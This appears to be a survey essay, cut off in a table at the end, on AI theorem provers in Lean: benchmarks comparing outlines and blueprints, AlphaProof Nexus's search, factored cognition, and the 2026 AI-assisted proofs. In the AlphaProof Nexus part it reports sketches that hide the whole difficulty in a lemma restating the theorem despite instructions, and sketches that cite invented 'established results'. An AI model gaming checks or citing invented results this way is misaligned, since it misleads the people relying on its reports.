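Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, offer a more current comparison. Their benchmark contains 110 theorems stated in Lean, from undergraduate to research level, most of them from Wikipedia. A model can attempt each theorem in three modes:

- In the bare mode, it receives the theorem's Lean statement and the definitions needed to state it.
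- In the sketch mode, it also receives intermediate lemmas stated in Lean, with `sorry` in place of their proofs.
- In the blueprint mode, it receives an informal proof that a human expert has checked, instead of the Lean lemmas.

Cao, Qiu and colleagues ran three models on 20 of the 110 theorems, which they chose to cover a range of difficulty and subjects.

| Model | Bare statement | Lemmas stated in Lean | Informal blueprint |
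|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Eventually more than Claude solved with Lean lemmas | Nearly the same as Claude | Nearly the same as Claude |
| Leanstral, a smaller model | Very few | Very few | Very few |

The Lean lemmas were the most useful kind of help for Claude. It proved as many theorems with them as with the informal blueprint, but faster and at a much lower cost, probably because it did not have to translate them into Lean.

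Claude proved as many theorems from a Lean sketch, which only states the lemmas, as from an informal blueprint, which also contains arguments for them. This tie is good evidence for the outline view. The comparison is close to the cleaner test missing from the nine-problem experiment in Goedel-Architect.

By contrast, outlines did not increase DeepSeek's score if it really solved more theorems from bare statements than Claude did with lemmas, and about as many as Claude when both had help. DeepSeek was slower than Claude but kept searching for longer. Cao, Qiu and colleagues describe Claude as quick to give up when a proof became complicated, so an outline may have helped Claude partly by keeping it working on the proof. Leanstral could fill some individual gaps but rarely finished a theorem, even with a plan.

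The sample is small, and the score of 14 may be close to the highest achievable. Six of the 20 theorems appear to have no complete formal proof in the benchmark, since their files contain only 14 to 32 lines of Lean. That leaves little room for intermediate lemmas, so the sketch mode may have hardly helped with those theorems.

The agent also had some help in the bare mode. Under the published prompt, it reads a file of hints and may consult Gemini, and only the passage about the informal blueprint is specific to one mode. In the guided modes, the outlines were unusually well suited to AI. While preparing the benchmark, Cao, Qiu and colleagues ran an AI agent on the informal proofs and rewrote passages where it got stuck, often by adding intermediate lemmas. A mathematician's first outline of an unsolved problem would not have been revised in this way.

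### A prover that writes its own outline

An outline can help a prover even when the prover writes it itself. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the outlines and proves the lemmas. It first attempts a problem directly by writing an informal proof, translating it into Lean and using the compiler's error messages to revise it.

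If a direct attempt fails, the model drafts an outline and writes a Lean proof of the goal from the proposed lemmas, whose own proofs may be left as `sorry` placeholders. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the goal. A second model call then judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal. If the outline passes, the system treats each lemma as a new goal and starts again with a direct attempt. It can keep several outlines for the same goal, and any of them can reuse a lemma proved for another.

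LEAP solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within two runs, given only their Lean statements. Kung and colleagues also built Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems at two levels of difficulty. The table shows how many problems different versions of the system solved, with the counts converted from percentages.

| Method, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic problems solved (of 30) | Advanced problems solved (of 30) |
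|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 separate attempts, without revision | 6 | 1 |
| One direct attempt with up to 20 revisions | 11 | Not reported |
| LEAP without sharing lemmas between outlines | 22 | 12 |
| Full LEAP | 25 | 17 |

None of these comparisons removes only the outline. In the closest one, LEAP without shared lemmas solved twice as many basic problems as direct proof with revisions. But LEAP also had two runs and could call the model many more times, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to outlines. The model wrote every outline itself, so it could not have received the answer from a finished proof or a stronger planner.

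The check on whether the lemmas are easier than the goal also mattered, at least for Putnam problem A5, which took LEAP the longest. Without this check, the system failed in eight runs. In one failed attempt, it unfolded the definitions in a goal to create a lemma, then folded them back to create another lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted each step as logically valid, since a statement follows from itself, but the outline left the original goal still to be proved.

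Kung and colleagues also tested whether a correct informal proof helps when the model has to write the complete Lean proof in one attempt. With up to 128 attempts per problem, it solved 20 per cent of the basic problems and 3.3 per cent of the advanced ones, the same as without an informal proof. They conclude that the main obstacle was producing valid Lean, not mathematical reasoning, which would explain why the informal proof didn't help.

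Kung and colleagues tried LEAP on research mathematics both with and without an existing argument. LEAP started from an informal proof of roughly 20 pages for part of Donald Knuth's problem about dividing a network into three cycles, and produced more than 5,000 lines of Lean. It received no reference proofs for nine Erdős problems, which it also proved. Another AI system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved those nine and so shown that they were within reach of AI, which means they were not a random sample of open problems.

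### Outlines that people and AI revised together

People often revise an outline while an AI system works on it. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Lean tools to a general coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 and used it to formalize a result from a November 2025 preprint about Brascamp–Lieb inequalities. These inequalities bound the integral of a product of functions that each depend on only part of the information about a point. A simple case bounds the volume of a solid by the areas of its shadows in three perpendicular directions.

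The agent, a Lean expert and a mathematician who had co-written the preprint finished the work in less than two weeks of intermittent collaboration, producing more than 8,000 lines of code. The two humans wrote hints and edited the blueprint. The agent added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems, some of which split the argument into smaller steps than the original plan did.

The agent also noticed that a lemma about spaces of dimension zero was false as stated, and added the hypothesis that a parameter β is zero. This was a small repair, and the final theorem excludes dimension zero anyway. The agent failed completely on another task because it could not convert between Lean's types for real numbers and nonnegative real numbers. It could finish only after people had arranged for these conversions, which an informal outline would normally not mention.

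Liu and colleagues say that the agent often reached dead ends when they asked it to prove a large theorem directly, but they did not test it on this theorem without a blueprint. They also tested the agent on the 2025 Putnam, where it solved 11 of the 12 problems with a tool that uses Gemini to write and check informal proofs, and 4 without it.

The remaining problem was again A5. Its central lemma is that alternating permutations, in which the numbers go up and down in turn, outnumber those with any other pattern of rises and falls. The agent repeatedly got stuck on this lemma and succeeded only after Liu and colleagues gave the lemma to a separate agent with its own workspace and hints from GPT-5.2. Even with informal proofs available, most of the remaining difficulty was in this one lemma.

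Zhu and colleagues tested a similar division of labour while developing LeanArchitect, their tool for extracting blueprints from Lean code. Their target was Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. If f is n times continuously differentiable around the segment from x to x + h, then

f(x + h) = Σₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ Dᵏf(x)[h, …, h]/k! + R,

where Dᵏf is the k-th derivative and the remainder is

R = 1/(n − 1)! × ∫₀¹ (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ Dⁿf(x + sh)[h, …, h] ds.

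Mathlib had only one-dimensional versions of the theorem. GPT-5 Pro drafted an informal proof and a Lean blueprint, and the commercial prover Aristotle tried to prove the lemmas. After GPT-5 Pro revised the blueprint, Aristotle proved all but three of its nodes.

The remaining lemmas used the wrong kind of derivative. For a function on an interval, the derivative at an endpoint should depend only on values in the interval, but the blueprint used Lean's ordinary two-sided derivative. For |t| on the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the derivative at 0 from within the interval is 1, but the two-sided derivative does not exist there, so Lean assigns it the value 0. People corrected the affected statements and proved the remaining lemmas by hand. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the blueprint had not reliably solved such problems, partly because Aristotle reported which lemmas it had failed to prove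 but not why.

Zhu and colleagues also found errors in human-written outlines when they used LeanArchitect to convert blueprints from five existing projects. The Carleson blueprint included a lemma that the proof did not use, because the Lean code relied on a related result. The blueprint for a project on Brownian motion was missing an edge in its dependency graph, which made a necessary lemma look unused. Other blueprints failed to mark results already in Mathlib, or recorded dependencies for statements but not for proofs. Such errors could mislead an AI prover that is allowed to use only the dependencies listed in the graph.

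The most serious example came from the prime number theorem project, where Terence Tao noticed that an AI-written proof about Erdős problem 392 used none of the surrounding lemmas. The Lean statement did not have its intended meaning, so the AI system had proved the wrong thing without needing the plan.

### What the comparisons measure

The table shows how many problems each prover failed to solve without a particular kind of help, and how many more it solved with that help. The last column is the net gain, since changing the setup may have made a prover fail on a few problems it had solved before.

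| Source | Help added | Unsolved without it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Human informal proofs, for a system already using sketches | 161 | 13 |
| Kung and colleagues | Correct informal proofs, for attempts without revision | 53 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | A tool that writes informal proofs with Gemini | 8 | 7 |
| Cao, Qiu and colleagues | Lemmas stated in Lean, for Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 |

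These figures come from different problems and budgets, so averaging them would be meaningless. Still, they suggest that an outline helps most when a prover can prove individual lemmas but cannot yet plan the whole proof. Weaker provers fail even with an outline, and stronger ones can often devise their own.

An outline taken from a finished proof includes information that people gained by proving the lemmas, so a large gain from using one doesn't directly measure how much discovery the outline contains. In Goedel-Architect and Numina-Lean-Agent, one model wrote the informal proofs and another wrote the Lean proofs, so the extra success may partly reflect the first model's mathematical ability.

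An AI prover's need for outside help can fall quickly. On the 2025 Putnam, Numina-Lean-Agent needed informal proofs from a second model for most of the problems, while LEAP solved all 12 with one model. But LEAP still wrote outlines when direct proof failed. As provers improve, they may benefit less from being given an outline but still need to write their own.

### A test that separates these effects

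A better experiment would give the same prover several kinds of help with the same theorems, and the same total budget each time. The budget should include the cost of writing the outline. These comparisons would separate the main effects:

| Help to test | Compare with | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| An outline by the prover's own model | The bare statement | The benefit of dividing the problem |
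| A stronger planner's outline, written before anyone had a proof | The model's own outline | The benefit of better planning |
| Lemma statements from the finished proof | The stronger planner's earlier outline | Information gained by completing the proof |
| The finished outline with a proof of its hardest lemma | The finished outline alone | How much difficulty is in that lemma |
| True lemmas that are irrelevant to the theorem | The bare statement | Whether extra material merely makes the prover keep trying |

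Researchers should also have the stronger planner attempt the theorems directly. If it can already prove most of them, its outlines may help mainly because it found the proofs before writing the outlines. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with provers of different strengths, since an outline that is essential for one prover may be useless to another.

If outlines written before the proofs let an AI prover solve most of the theorems it had failed on, that would strongly support the outline view. If the prover could do this only with lemma statements taken from finished proofs, much of the discovery would have happened while people were working out those proofs. If it still failed until it received the hardest lemma's proof, the hard-lemma view would fit the results better.

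Finding suitable theorems is the difficult part. Cao, Qiu and colleagues plan to add 20 statements to their benchmark every six months, but a model may already have seen proofs of well-known theorems from Wikipedia during training. The experiment needs recent results whose authors kept dated outlines from before they had a proof, along with outlines that people later abandoned.

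## Whether the search for an outline can be split into many small trials

An outline taken from a finished proof shows little about how anyone finds one. If many short attempts can produce an outline, and someone can check each attempt separately, people and AI systems could assemble a large discovery from small tasks. If short attempts can't produce one, whoever writes the outline still takes the decisive step, however easy it becomes to prove lemmas.

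Two proposals from AI safety research depend on the answer to a general form of this question. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018 to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from this stronger system. The method assumes that people can solve hard problems by dividing them among workers who each see only a small part. The research organization Ought called this assumption factored cognition and studied it.

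Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2018 that many brief efforts might not add up to what one person learns by studying a subject for a long time. John Wentworth argued in 2022 that groups of people have a poor record of solving hard problems this way. Mathematics in Lean is a favourable case for factored cognition because the kernel checks each worker's proof, so workers don't have to trust each other. Somebody still has to split the problem, but a defender can answer that many workers could also try to work out how to split it.

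### Why feedback on an outline comes late

Lean checks the proof of each lemma as soon as someone submits it, and it also checks the step that combines the lemmas. But the outline yields a theorem only when every lemma has been proved. Even 19 proved lemmas out of 20 do not confirm the outline, because the remaining one may contain all the difficulty. A disproof of a single lemma can refute the outline as early as the first day.

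Anyone who runs many trials therefore needs an early sign of which outlines deserve more work. The number of proved lemmas is a poor sign, since one lemma can contain the whole problem while the others are easy. Testing the most doubtful lemma first works better. Suppose that 19 lemmas are certain to hold, one has a 36 per cent chance, and each takes a day to test. If we leave the doubtful lemma until last and start again after every failure, we need about 56 days on average. If we test it first, we need about 22. But this requires knowing which lemma is doubtful, and Langlands and Wiles both misjudged that.

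### How repair changes the odds

In the earlier example, an outline with 20 independent lemmas, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, works about 36 per cent of the time, so we would need to try about 2.8 such outlines on average to find one that works.

The cost depends on what we do after a failure. If we discard the whole outline at the first bad lemma and write another, the average number of lemmas we test before one outline succeeds is

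(1 − pⁿ)/((1 − p)pⁿ),

where n is the number of lemmas and p is the chance that each one holds. If we can replace only the bad lemma with another that has the same chance, the average is n/p. For 20 lemmas the results are:

| Chance for each lemma | Chance that the whole outline works | Tests if every failure means a new outline | Tests if we replace only the failed lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 36 | 21 |
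| 90% | 12% | 72 | 22 |
| 70% | 0.08% | About 4,200 | 29 |
| 50% | About 1 in a million | About 2.1 million | 40 |

Repairing failed lemmas one by one makes a mediocre planner usable, though it hardly helps an excellent one. A planner whose lemmas hold only half the time, but who can repair them individually, needs about as many tests as a planner whose lemmas hold 95 per cent of the time but who starts again after every failure.

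Real repairs often reopen other lemmas, so the repair radius matters. Suppose that each failure leaves r lemmas to test, counting the replacement and any others that must change. Each original lemma then takes 1/(1 − (1 − p)r) tests on average, as long as (1 − p)r is below 1. For 20 lemmas with p = 0.7, the total is 29 tests when r = 1, 50 when r = 2 and 200 when r = 3. When r = 4, each test removes one lemma from the list but adds 1.2 on average, so the list tends to grow. Zhang and colleagues describe something similar in long AI runs, where an agent can get trapped in a rapidly growing number of unproductive subproblems.

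The calculation changes again if failures share a cause. If all 20 lemmas depend on one assumption that is right 95 per cent of the time, and they all hold or all fail with it, the outline works 95 per cent of the time instead of 36 per cent. But when the outline fails, replacing a single lemma does not help, as in the attempt to use √−5 without unique factorization.

Different outlines can also share a mistake. If five outlines are independent and each has a 36 per cent chance of working, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one works. But suppose there is an even chance that every outline this planner would think of contains the same fatal mistake, and that otherwise each one independently works 72 per cent of the time. A single outline still has a 36 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one of five works is only about 50 per cent, and even a thousand outlines cannot raise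 it above that. Copies of one AI model may well share mistakes in this way, so a thousand trials can improve the chance of success far less than they would if they were independent.

### How AlphaProof Nexus searches for outlines

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for outlines by repeated trial. It starts from a theorem stated in Lean with `sorry` in place of a proof. Several copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edit this file into proof sketches, which are outlines whose lemmas may still contain `sorry`. They get feedback from the compiler after every edit. They can also send unproved lemmas to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind prover, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report that it failed.

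Each sketch that compiles joins a shared population, even if it still has gaps. The system also stores every lemma that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, so that no other copy of the model has to repeat the work. At the start of each episode, a copy receives one sketch to improve and two others for inspiration. The system sometimes adds an instruction, such as to combine earlier ideas or to try a completely new approach.

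An evolutionary search requires a way to compare sketches, but Lean checks only whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks up to seven sketches at a time, and the system turns the rankings into Elo scores, like those used in chess. The system then chooses mostly among the 64 best sketches, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

The raters guess at an outline's value long before Lean can confirm it. Under their instructions, the most important criterion is whether the strategy could work for the full theorem, followed by what the sketch leaves unproved. A sketch may leave out routine technical steps, but not the central insight. A sketch with routine gaps should rank above one with no gaps but a hopeless strategy, even if AlphaProof has failed to fill the gaps.

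One example is Erdős problem 125. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums a + b, with a from A and b from B, have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed fraction of the numbers up to N for every large N. AlphaProof proved several bounds on sizes but not the main lemma, that the lower density is zero. The model treated this lemma as too large a step and split it. One part was to find powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, like 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256, and another was to bound the sums at those scales. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

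Nearly equal powers help because the last k base-3 digits of a number in A contribute less than half of 3ᵏ, and the last m base-4 digits of a number in B contribute less than a third of 4ᵐ. If 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are close enough, these contributions together cover only about five-sixths of the range up to 3ᵏ. The fraction of numbers that are sums of a number in A and a number in B therefore shrinks each time we move to a suitable larger scale, and repeating this makes it as small as we like. In this example, the decisive step became part of the outline after a lemma had failed, much as Lakatos would have expected.

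### What the solved problems have in common

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on all 353 Erdős problems that the Formal Conjectures repository had stated in Lean by early February 2026. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the 344 it failed to solve. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

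The nine proofs are short, and six of them build or divide a set using widely separated blocks or very fast-growing numbers. The proof for a variant of problem 138 is shorter still. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however we colour the numbers from 1 to N red and blue, some k evenly spaced numbers have the same colour. For example, W(3) = 9 and W(4) = 35. The variant was whether the difference between W(k + 1) and W(k) tends to infinity, and the system proved that this difference is at least k.

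To see why, we can start with a colouring of the numbers below W(k) that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour, and add k more numbers one at a time. We colour each new number red unless that would complete k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case we colour it blue. This can fail only if some new number x would complete both a red progression with step r and a blue one with step b. Each progression must already contain one of the added numbers, so r and b are both less than k. But then x − rb is in both progressions, b steps back along the red one and r steps back along the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

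The model can write out a proof this short in a single attempt, so Lean can confirm the outline almost immediately. Late feedback, which makes outlines hard to search for, is much less of a problem here. The success therefore does not show how well the method would work on an outline with hundreds of lemmas.

We can make a rough count of new outlines from what Tsoukalas and colleagues say about each proof.

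| Erdős problem | Main idea | Earlier work they mention |
|---|---|---|
| 12, two questions | Separated blocks without three evenly spaced numbers | A small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also work |
| 26, a variant | Blocks chosen by the Chinese remainder theorem | Imre Ruzsa's counterexample to the original question is similar |
| 846 | Turn the edges of a graph into points in the plane | The result also follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales |
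| 125 | Match powers of 3 with powers of 4 | No close precedent |
| 138, a variant | Extend a colouring one number at a time | No close precedent |
| 152 | Count neighbouring sums | No close precedent |
| 741, two questions | Alternating blocks; long gaps that each contain one number | No close precedent |

By this count, four of the nine solutions are close to known constructions, so at most five needed an outline without a close precedent. The true number may be lower than five, because a precedent can exist without anyone having mentioned it.

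Part of the discovery in the OEIS conjectures was made in stating them, before they were proved. One of them gives a precise formula for the approximate number of subsets of 1, 2, …, n whose average is a whole number. Tsoukalas and colleagues remark that much of the work there was in finding the formula to conjecture. The proof confirmed a formula that someone else had already reached by intuition.

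### Many weak attempts or one long one

The elaborate search was not essential. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a basic agent, in which copies of the same model work separately and get feedback only from the compiler. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved all nine. They had chosen those nine because the full system could solve them, so the comparison, if anything, favored the full system. The full system was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but cost about twice as much on most of the others.

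Model strength mattered much more. When they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller models, 100 attempts solved none of the nine, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. This is evidence against the idea that many weak attempts can replace a few strong ones. It is not conclusive, because they gave the smaller models neither the shared population nor the raters, and factored cognition depends on workers building on each other's results.

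In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave newer general-purpose models the same 492 conjectures, a simple set of tools and up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per success. Adamczewski did not recheck the Lean statements, so some of these conjectures may have been easy only because the Lean statement does not match the intended conjecture. A more complex agent that could delegate work to other agents did no better on a sample of 100 conjectures.

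*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated attempts with a single long one. In its system, also called h1, the model edits a Lean file for a limited number of turns and is not told to write an outline. If the proof is incomplete, another model call summarizes what worked and what failed, and the next round continues from the summary and the current file. On five of the Erdős problems, using the same model as AlphaProof Nexus, one long h1 attempt did better than three separate attempts by the basic agent, and for less money. It also did at least as well as the full system without costing more.

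Their results also weaken an argument for outlines from the Goedel-Architect experiments, in which repeated runs without a blueprint did much worse than the full system. With the same model, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems in one long attempt at each, against 597 for the best of four Goedel-Architect runs guided by informal proofs. The runs without a blueprint may have done worse because their simple loop was poor, not because they lacked a blueprint.

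A long attempt in h1 is a chain of short ones. Successful chains had up to 1,123 rounds, and each round began with notes from the one before. This resembles Ought's picture of workers who see only part of a problem, except that every worker in h1 is a frontier model and works on the whole file. Passing lessons from each trial to the next seems to help, and this isn't possible with independent trials.

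### Whether repeated trials find new outlines

On the optimistic reading, these systems show that trial and error can find outlines. Nobody gave AlphaProof Nexus a strategy for the nine problems. Problem 12 had been open since 1970, and several papers had made partial progress on it. Even if a small change to the original construction was enough, specialists had missed it for more than fifty years. Adamczewski also found that the share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear limit up to $200 per conjecture.

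A sceptic could argue that repeated trials find only outlines close to known ones. The precedents for problems 12, 26 and 846 support this, and so do the failures. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best-rated sketches for a sample of unsolved problems, they found that the system often put the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. Other sketches relied on "established results" that the model had invented. Both kinds of sketch lacked the central idea despite their high ratings.

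Adamczewski's spending trend fits either reading. The best model resolved 44 per cent of the sample at $200 per conjecture. If the trend continued, resolving 94 per cent would require a limit of about $20 million per conjecture. Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention, and the OEIS entries for nearly half of them list no links or references. The success rate may therefore rise with spending only because the model solves more of the neglected problems that a specialist could have solved.

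For the nine Erdős problems, the evidence favours a position between the two readings. Repeated trials found short outlines that combine familiar techniques in ways nobody had published, but none introduced a new kind of object like Perelman's quantity μ. Much human work also adapts known constructions, which weakens this objection. Zhang's theorem on prime gaps, for example, used methods from the 1980s.

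To separate the readings, we need to measure how far an outline is from earlier work without knowing who wrote it. Before a run, specialists could list the closest known constructions and the approaches they would try. Afterwards, other specialists could be given the successful outlines mixed with outlines from human papers on similar problems, and compare each one with that list. If AI systems succeeded only where the list already contained the main idea, the sceptical reading would be right about those systems.

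Withholding a historical discovery would be a stricter test. Researchers could train a model only on mathematics published before 2013, give it Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım's work on prime gaps, and see whether repeated trials produce Maynard's weights. These weights are a clear example of a better outline because they removed the need for Zhang's estimate. Producing them would be strong evidence that trials can find such outlines, and the number of attempts would indicate how much searching this takes. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on less text might be weaker overall.

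The records of a search such as AlphaProof Nexus could provide an easier test. For each solved problem, we could find the first sketch that contained the decisive lemma and check how it was rated before the lemma was proved. If such sketches usually had higher ratings than their rivals, a system could recognize a good outline early and concentrate its trials there. Otherwise, the search would have to nearly complete many outlines to find one that works, and the computation required would rise steeply with the length of the proof.

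## Who supplied the ideas in the AI-assisted proofs of 2026

If people write outlines and machines fill in lemmas, this should show in theorems that nobody had proved before an AI system worked on them. Five cases from 2026 drew wide attention: Erdős problem 1196, the unit-distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, a batch of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, and the Riemann hypothesis. For each, we need to know who chose the approach, who found the decisive step, who filled in the details, and how others checked the result. Lean helps only with the checking, because its kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. For the rest, we depend mostly on what the people and companies involved have chosen to say.

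### An approach that specialists had overlooked

Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. It asks how large the sum of 1/(a log a) over such a set can be when every member a is large. The answer is at most 1, plus an error that tends to zero as the smallest member grows. An AI system found a way to prove this that specialists had overlooked.

The proof uses the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool for studying primes. Λ(n) is log p if n is a positive power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The values of Λ at the divisors of n add up to log n. For n = 12, the divisors where Λ is not 0 are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

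We can therefore define a random walk that starts at a very large number and moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12, it moves to 6 or to 3 with probability 0.28 each, and to 4 with probability 0.44. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so the walk visits at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting the set's members therefore sum to at most 1.

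With a suitable choice of starting point, the probability of visiting n is close to 1/(n log n). To check that these values are consistent, we add up the ways of reaching n from a larger number nq:

Σ 1/(nq log(nq)) × Λ(q)/log(nq) = 1/n × Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ≈ 1/(n log n),

where the sums run over q. The last step works because Λ is 1 on average. The sum in Erdős's problem is therefore close to a sum of probabilities that cannot exceed 1.

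The ingredients were familiar, and number theorists regularly prove estimates like those that remain. The new idea was to let Λ determine the steps of the walk. This idea belongs to the outline by the test of first appearance, and an AI system supplied it, so the roles were nearly the reverse of those in the general claim. LeanMarathon later formalized the theorem, so its correctness is not in doubt.

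### A theorem from number theory applied to points in the plane

OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture on 20 May 2026. The conjecture was that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than n^(1 + δ) for every fixed δ above 0. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

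The classical way to get many such pairs is to use a square grid. The vectors (±1, ±8), (±8, ±1), (±4, ±7) and (±7, ±4) all have length √65, so a point far from the edge of the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance. If we shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, we get about 8n pairs. Some other distances give more neighbours, but on a grid the number of neighbours never grows as fast as a fixed power of n.

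The points of a square grid are the Gaussian integers. The disproof replaces them with the integers of number fields of higher degree, projected onto the plane. Suppose, for example, that a field of degree d gave n = 100ᵈ points and 2ᵈ vectors of length 1. Each point would then have about n^0.15 neighbours, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The discriminant of a field measures how thinly its integers are spread. To get this kind of growth, we need fields of ever higher degree whose discriminants grow at most exponentially with the degree. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 provides such fields.

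The hardest part of the proof was thus a theorem that had already been published, and the discovery was that it applied to a question in geometry. As in Ian Stewart's example of two problems with the same pattern, seeing the connection required having both subjects in mind. OpenAI credits its model with making the connection.

The later Lean version, for which Boris Alexeev guided the model Sol through the existing argument, fits the general claim much better.

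### A counterexample with almost no outline

The Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old in 2026, was that a map whose formulas are polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 at every point, and its inverse is the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

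On a Sunday night in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture is false. Anthropic's top model had found a counterexample that day, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal article by Ben Cohen and Joshua Robinson carried by Hindustan Times.

We can verify such a counterexample with only the polynomials and two different points that the map sends to the same place. A computer algebra system can calculate the determinant and evaluate the map at both points. The result has almost no outline because there are no lemmas to delegate. The same was true of the operation on the integers that settled a question about magmas in the Equational Theories Project, where the whole idea was in the object itself.

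Finding the polynomials may still have required a plan, such as choosing which family of maps to search. Alpöge credited the model with the counterexample, but the announcement does not establish who narrowed the search. The case therefore suggests that not every discovery takes the form of an outline, but it does little to show who does the planning.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

Reports of OpenAI's October release give different totals. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) counts manuscripts, Understanding AI gives 706 "significant results", and a Hindustan Times report from the same week mentions more than 300 findings. The first two totals can both be right, because several manuscripts may support one result, or a few may be too minor to count as significant. The third is only a lower bound and may cover just part of the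 release. None of the totals measures how many approaches were new, since hundreds of papers could apply the same few methods.

Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. The others could contain errors, as OpenAI itself acknowledged.

Expert opinion on how new the approaches are is available for only a small part of the release. One of its results concerns a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a statement of this type: for some number σ below 1, no zero has real part greater than σ. Human experts have unpacked that proof, which Quanta contrasts with other recent AI proofs, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering". That judgement is about the theorem's consequences, which could be enormous even if its proof adapted an old method.

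Alpöge writes that he immediately recognized one of OpenAI's arguments as a version of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 method with an important feature missing. He still called the release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history", so he evidently did not think that using an old method made the results minor. He also praised the good taste of the people involved at OpenAI, which suggests that they helped choose the problems, a real contribution but not an outline of the solution.

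Before drawing conclusions about the whole release, specialists would need to compare the arguments in a random sample of manuscripts with earlier work, as in the blind comparison proposed for AlphaProof Nexus.

### From Stepanov's method to the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from certain well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a Lean proof of this that he said he had found with Claude, with a four-page note in place of a paper. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in arithmetic progressions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and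 about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments in the code.

Alpöge started from Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about curves over finite fields. The main task in that proof is to bound the number N of points on a curve. In simplified form, we look for a nonzero polynomial that vanishes to a high order at all N points. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it vanishes to order m at each point, then mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m. With D = 60, simple zeros give only N ≤ 60, while zeros of order 10 give N ≤ 6.

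We detect zeros of high order by taking derivatives, but we have no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form on one group into an automorphic form on another, and each lift in the chain is the analogue of one more order of vanishing. For a sum of Λ(n) over the numbers up to X, the chain has √X lifts, or 1,000 if X is a million.

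### What Alpöge credits to Claude

The long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* let readers separate some of Alpöge's contributions from Claude's. Alpöge says that he had the two of them try to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy setting", and that he guided them to the right analogous situation. The ideas from the toy setting then "led us to examine chaining theta lifts". He credits the length √X to Claude alone, and says there were tens of similar contributions.

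Other writers have made this more definite, but their accounts disagree. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of the chain as well. Alpöge's own word is "us", which supports neither version. The difference matters because the chain is the approach to the hardest part of the proof, and its length is a choice within that approach.

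Alpöge also gives a dated timeline. The table combines the entries that HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and thezvi report with the date of the release.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
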